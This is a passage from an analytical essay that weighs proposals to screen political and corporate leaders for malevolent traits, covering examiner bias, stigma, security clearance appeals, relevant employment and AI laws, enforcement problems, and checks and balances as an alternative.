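Clinton and Trump voters each thought the other side's candidate was more psychopathic. In 2017 the match between voter and candidate accounted for about 60% of the variation that the rest of the analysis left unexplained, a very large effect for this kind of research. The samples may not represent American voters, and we can't tell from the ratings who was right. Clinton voters' ratings of the two candidates differed by more than two points, while Trump voters' ratings differed by about half a point. The larger gap could reflect stronger partisanship among Clinton voters or a real difference between the candidates, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

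It isn't obvious that professionals should comment on politicians, even though they know more about psychopathy than voters do. The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater Rule forbids psychiatrists to give a professional opinion on the mental health of public figures they haven't examined in person. It is named after Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, whom more than a thousand psychiatrists called unfit in a magazine survey. The association reaffirmed the rule in March 2017, after a flurry of publications about Trump. The psychologist John Gartner nonetheless founded an organisation called Duty to Warn, which declared that Trump had an incurable "malignant narcissism".

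In *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* (2018), Ken Dekleva, a psychiatrist who profiles world leaders, argues for loosening the Goldwater Rule. Profiles of the Israeli and Egyptian leaders helped President Carter negotiate at Camp David, and Dekleva worries that the rule discourages younger colleagues from such work. But he admits that nobody has rigorously checked how well the profiles perform, and that many psychological tests have norms only for white Western men. He also doubts that calling leaders narcissistic is informative, since it "becomes a bit like calling bright persons smart."

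A screening programme would avoid the objection behind the Goldwater Rule, because the examiner would meet the candidate, but the examiner could still be biased towards whoever pays them. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested for this bias in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on the PCL-R and on a scale that predicts sexual reoffending. Some experts believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations.

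A shift of that size would matter a great deal near a cut-off. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and screeners flag anyone more than 1.28 standard deviations above the average, which is 10% of people. If a hostile examiner adds 0.85 standard deviations to every score, the share flagged rises to about a third. The 0.85 shift is the largest effect in the experiment, so this example is closer to a worst case than a forecast. But the examiners were trained experts using a standard instrument, and their belief about who had hired them was enough to shift their scores. An examiner who owes their career to the governing party would be under much more pressure.

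Taylor (2021), in *The Problem of Pathocracy*, wants every government to employ psychologists to assess potential leaders. He concedes that these psychologists would become kingmakers and might be corrupted themselves, but he thinks this is much less hazardous than having no safeguards. His main example casts doubt on this proposal. Communist authorities arrested and tortured Andrzej Łobaczewski, the Polish psychologist whose ideas Taylor builds on, for studying how disordered people take over governments. It seems very unlikely that those authorities would have let state psychologists disqualify the party's leaders.

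### Stigma and judgement in advance

An accurate result can also do unjustified harm, depending on how people react to it. Colleen Berryessa and Barclay Wohlstetter pooled experiments on this in *The Psychopathic "Label" and Effects on Punishment Outcomes* (2019). Participants typically read about an offender, and only some are told that he is a psychopath. Overall, the label led people to favour harsher punishment and to see the offender as more dangerous. Unlike these offenders, a candidate who fails a screening test may have done nothing wrong, so the label would be the main thing strangers know about him.

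That strengthens the objection that it is unfair to judge people on innate traits or brain scans before they act. Althaus and Baumann reply that selection already favours innate traits such as intelligence. This works reasonably well for a single powerful post, since nobody has a right to be a minister and a lack of concern for other people seems at least as relevant to the job as a low test score. It works much less well for consequences beyond the post, because a label of malevolence marks someone as wicked and a failed intelligence test doesn't. The objection also assumes that these traits can't change, which goes too far, although a permanent label is harder to defend if they can. Genes explain only part of the variation, and *What is malevolence?* cites a small study in which compassion-based therapy reduced psychopathic traits in detained boys more than standard treatment did.

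In the same post, Nguyen, Althaus and Harris argue that demonising malevolent people makes them harder to detect. If suspecting a colleague means condemning him as a monster, most people will avoid suspecting him until the evidence is overwhelming, and by then he may be in charge. Someone who thinks in degrees can put the chance that he is malevolent at 30% and keep watching. Fear of the label can also lead people to rationalise their own darker motives as noble. The three writers insist that compassion doesn't require trust, and that one can feel sorry for a person while removing him from power.

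The argument that less stigma leads to better detection is plausible, but it comes without a supporting experiment, and less stigma might instead make people more tolerant of cruel bosses. The argument does give another reason not to publish screening results, since publicly flagging someone would add to the stigma.

Despite their advice, one reader who commented on the post, calling it a "fantastic article", demanded blanket monitoring by brain scan. The reader wrote that people with psychopathic traits should have to disclose their status to anyone entering a relationship with them, and that the state should prevent them from having children. The reader, who had once worked for a sadistic boss, said that such people "are not fully human."

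## Proposed safeguards and their limits

Althaus and Baumann proposed reserving intrusive tests for very influential posts instead of monitoring everyone, much as the United States reserves its most thorough background investigations for people who need top-secret clearance. They concede that such an investigation arguably violates privacy and that people would reject it for a routine job. But people tolerate it when the stakes are high, and candidates for powerful posts have a reason to cooperate because they want to look trustworthy.

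Two imaginary cases help show how much protection a safeguard gives. In the first, a company tests its finalists for chief executive in good faith, but the test is sometimes wrong. In the second, a ruling party controls the body that tests everyone who wants to hold office.

### Few posts, private results

One reader of the 2020 essay feared that nobody would talk to or hire a person labeled malevolent, and suggested a milder term such as "potentially too risky to be in a position of great power". One of the authors replied that results should generally stay private, and that a high score should keep someone from becoming a senator or the head of a leading AI company but leave most jobs open to them.

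This works well for the honest company, because a wrongly rejected finalist can find another job. But a dangerous finalist can also find one, with an employer who doesn't know the result. The reply also doesn't reconcile privacy with the essay's aim of creating common knowledge.

The ruling party would probably welcome privacy, because the party could then bar an opponent without showing anyone the evidence. Restricting the tests to powerful posts wouldn't hinder the party either, since its opponents are seeking those posts.

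### What a security clearance adds

The essay's proposal lacks an appeal process like the one for American security clearances. Under Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, an agency that refuses a clearance must normally explain why in writing and let the person reply with a lawyer's help. The person can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. An honest employer could adopt the same process.

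The head of the agency appoints the panel, however, so the panel offers less protection when the agency's leaders want a particular result. The Atomic Energy Commission held a formal hearing before it withdrew the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954. In 2022, 55 years after he died, the Department of Energy vacated that decision, citing a flawed process.

Security clearances also don't cover the people Althaus and Baumann worry about most. American presidents and members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, and a Czech reader of the essay believed the Czech president needed no clearance either. One of the authors added that clearance investigations seem to look mostly for impulsive behaviour such as crime and drug use, so they would often miss a careful, strategic person.

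The same reply mentioned that about 5.1 million Americans held a clearance, so a check meant for sensitive posts can reach millions of people. Some later ideas would extend malevolence testing further. Jamie Harris hoped that recruitment firms would sell tests to ordinary employers, partly to build a culture of screening. *What is malevolence?* lists as a research question whether AI companies could screen users by what they type and cut off the dangerous ones.

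### Questions the essay leaves open

Althaus and Baumann don't say who would run the tests, who could appeal or what would stop a government from faking results. A reader raised the last problem in the comments, fearing that malevolent people would take over the concept and start a witch hunt. The person who replied said better science should make false accusations harder, but admitted not knowing what could be done about people who will use any means to smear an opponent.

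Candidates could choose a second examiner, as the Soviet dissident Leonid Plyushch asked to do. Rival parties could appoint the examiners jointly, or a foreign laboratory could score the recordings again. Any of these safeguards would help the company catch its own mistakes. But they would restrain a government only if courts or a free press could punish it for refusing them, and a ruling party strong enough to fake results may well control both.

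Accepting partial adoption makes the proposal more practical but has a similar weakness. A later comment from the proposers' side describes a dilemma for political parties. If moderate narcissism and Machiavellianism help leaders to inspire followers and seize opportunities, a party that excludes everyone with even small signs of these traits may lose to a party that tolerates them. Partial adoption could therefore give power to the organisations that care least about character. Excluding only extreme cases would reduce this disadvantage, because a party would lose fewer talented people.

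Treating malevolence as a matter of degree lets an honest company weigh a borderline score against a candidate's record, but it also lets a ruling party set the cut-off wherever it likes.

### Aiming only at the extreme

The essay is more cautious about genetic selection. It warns that shifting personality traits by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good, so it suggests rejecting only embryos with polygenic scores in the top 1% or so. It also refrains from public advocacy and calls for more research on avoiding harm.

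The claim that this would barely change the average is right. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top 1% lowers the average score by about 0.03 standard deviations. But it would miss most of the people it is meant to prevent. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.3 with the adult trait, which is probably generous for personality. Even if every parent took part, the cut-off would exclude only about 5.5% of the people who would have been in the top 1% for the trait. Parents could prevent more of these births by lowering the cut-off, but they would discard many more embryos that would have grown into ordinary people.

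It is sensible for two writers on a small forum to hold back from advocacy, but their restraint wouldn't stop a government from trying to breed out rebelliousness.

### Information first, cut-offs later

Jamie Harris suggested starting screening where mistakes would matter less, with smaller AI companies before leading ones and civil servants before politicians. He also proposed testing it at effective altruist organisations, including ones like his own.

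For an honest employer, treating the result as one piece of information is safer than using a fixed cut-off, because a good work history can outweigh a bad result. But this flexibility also gives a biased manager more discretion. A fixed cut-off is the same for everyone, and an outsider can check whether the employer applied it. Flexible use therefore needs a written reason for each rejection, which Harris doesn't discuss.

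He saw flexible use as an easier first step, even where he hoped for binding cut-offs eventually. Flexible use is therefore a weak long-term safeguard, since people who accept it may later get binding cut-offs as well. He also noted that an organisation might be more open to testing its staff when it was "looking to make cuts" and wanted reasons to get rid of people. Such an employer has a motive to believe a false positive, because the result gives it a reason to dismiss someone.

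Trials in low-risk settings would reveal practical problems, such as how often people challenge their results. They would reveal much less about cheating, because people have less reason to cheat when less depends on the result. A trial at a cooperative charity also cannot show how a ruling party would use the test.

### Checking what people have done

Clive Boddy, a management researcher who studies psychopaths in companies, called in 2016 for psychopathy screening for public leadership positions. Clare Harris, who comments on the forum as Clare_Diane, notes that one of his cases is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. We can't know whether a test would have flagged Enron's executives, but Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, warned the chairman about the accounting months before the collapse, and the company failed to act on her warning properly.

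The 2024 post puts more weight on this kind of evidence. It recommends better background checks, which can be more invasive for more powerful positions. It also suggests giving whistleblowers a place to report concerns, and perhaps prizes or help with legal costs, while taking care not to encourage false reports. Finally, it recommends that journalists investigate people who look likely to gain great power, whether or not they seem malevolent, which avoids singling anyone out by personality.

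In a later comment under the 2020 essay, Althaus wrote that he had become more pessimistic about "technology-centric" approaches and more optimistic about investigative journalism and whistleblowing. When a reader objected that most voters follow their group whatever journalists find, he replied that a few percent of voters decide many elections. He thought reporting might matter most before a party has rallied around a candidate.

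Evidence about conduct is easier for a wrongly accused person to rebut than a physiological test result. A candidate can answer an allegation of fraud with bank records, but it is hard to see how anyone could rebut a claim that their pupils didn't dilate enough. Evidence about conduct is also harder for a ruling party to control, because it comes from many sources, such as former colleagues and leaked documents, while a single body runs the test. The party can still jail journalists and invent allegations, and a malevolent person who is careful may leave no evidence of misconduct.

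Clare Harris is interested in behavioural tests that people don't know they are taking. Some police forces secretly give officers a chance to act dishonestly and watch what they do. Such tests measure what people actually do and are hard to fake, but they take a lot of staff and money. A hostile government could also use them to entrap its critics.

She is also more hopeful about ratings by colleagues if the person rated can't work out who said what. Even then, she expects people to be less frank about someone who already has the power to retaliate. An employer should therefore collect the ratings before promoting someone. The people who read them should know that a narcissist can have devoted followers as well as enemies.

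### What the law already forbids

Some laws already restrict tests of this kind:

| Law | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Employee Polygraph Protection Act (US, 1988) | Most private employers may not use lie detectors on applicants or staff | Federal, state and local governments are exempt |
| Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | Employers may not require a medical examination before making a job offer | They may require one after an offer if everyone entering that job takes it |
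| EU AI Act (these bans have applied since February 2025) | Nobody may use AI to infer emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons, or to predict crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Tests without AI, and systems used exclusively for national security |

The polygraph law has the most useful detail. In the few cases where a private employer may use a polygraph, the person can stop the test at any time and the examiner may not ask about political beliefs. Before taking action against the person, the employer must discuss the results with them and have other evidence. These rules would suit a malevolence test too. But the law covers machines used to judge honesty, so it might not apply to one used to judge callousness.

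Under the disability law, a brain scan would probably count as a medical examination. Some questionnaires count too. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had required employees seeking promotion to answer questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which clinicians use to help diagnose mental disorders. A test that measured only honesty or ordinary personality traits would be less likely to count.

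In Europe, software that measured a job applicant's pupils to see whether cruelty distressed the applicant would probably break the ban on inferring emotions. The ban on predicting crime is less relevant, because a minister can be cruel without breaking the law.

All three laws would restrain honest companies far more than a ruling party. The American polygraph law covers private employers such as supermarkets but exempts government agencies such as the Department of Justice, and a party with a secure majority can change a law that restricts it.

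### Who would make a politician take the test?

The philosopher Michael Plant raised the problem of enforcement. He thought tests might work in a large organisation such as a civil service, which controls who gets promoted. He was less optimistic about elections, where no system can make candidates take a test. He expected a "really sneaky" person to lie or refuse. He added that employers could already test for psychopathy but don't, which suggests strong resistance.

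Althaus agreed that elections were harder, but thought it conceivable that voters would one day demand such tests. He pointed out that at least 5,000 American companies used honesty tests in 1984. Companies gave about 1.7 million polygraph tests to staff and applicants in 1985, before Congress banned most of them. He argued that if companies would use tests that people could easily cheat, some would surely use a valid one.

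His figures show that employers are willing to test, but also that they will buy a bad test in enormous numbers, so wide adoption would be poor evidence that a malevolence test works. We can learn little about voters from them. The 2020 essay itself raises the "frightening possibility" that some voters want leaders who are at least moderately malevolent.

If enough voters did want testing, a legislature could require it. Jamie Harris quotes Saulius Šimčikas's suggestion that most people would support a law making candidates take the test and publish the result. A survey could check this. Such a law would leave the final decision with voters, but if failing the test disqualified candidates, whoever ran it would control who could stand. Iran's Guardian Council, half of whose members the Supreme Leader appoints, already has that power, and let only six of 80 registered candidates stand for president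 in 2024. Plant's objection therefore leaves an awkward choice, because a test will miss the people who refuse it unless someone can enforce it, and that person would then have power over elections.

### Limiting power instead

Another approach is to limit what any office-holder can do. Courts that can overrule a president, auditors who can open a company's books and fixed terms of office constrain all leaders, malevolent or not. Because nobody is tested, nobody is labeled malevolent, rightly or wrongly. Althaus and Baumann accept that checks and balances, the separation of powers and democracy have probably already done much to limit leaders' power. In the comments, one of them called structural reforms "more promising" overall, though less neglected.

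Limits on power also restrain people whom no personality test would flag. On the discussion site LessWrong, a reader of *What is malevolence?* argued that most people behave much worse once nobody can punish them, citing colonialism and the English enclosures, in which landowners took over common land that poor people had relied on. Althaus agreed that power corrupts but thought that character still mattered. He contrasted King Leopold II, whose soldiers in the Congo cut off the hands of workers who missed their rubber quotas, with William Bentinck, a British governor in India who banned the burning of widows. The reader answered that tens of millions had died in famines under British rule. Both can be right, since Leopold's cruelty made colonial rule worse and the lack of any check on him let it continue for so long.

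A ruling party can dismantle checks on its power, just as it can capture a testing body. But there is good reason to establish independent courts and a free press before introducing a personality test, because honest testing depends on them to expose forgery, while they can work without it.

A board can limit what its chief executive may do and still consider character when deciding whom to appoint. After the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, the philosopher William MacAskill said he now put even more weight on governance, meaning oversight and incentives. Clare Harris agreed that these matter but doubted that they could fully protect an organisation from a malevolent leader. She cited a review of scandals at non-profit organisations that found that the preventive measures researchers had studied, such as audits and internal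 controls, all applied to the organisation as a whole. The reviewers wanted more research on individuals as well.
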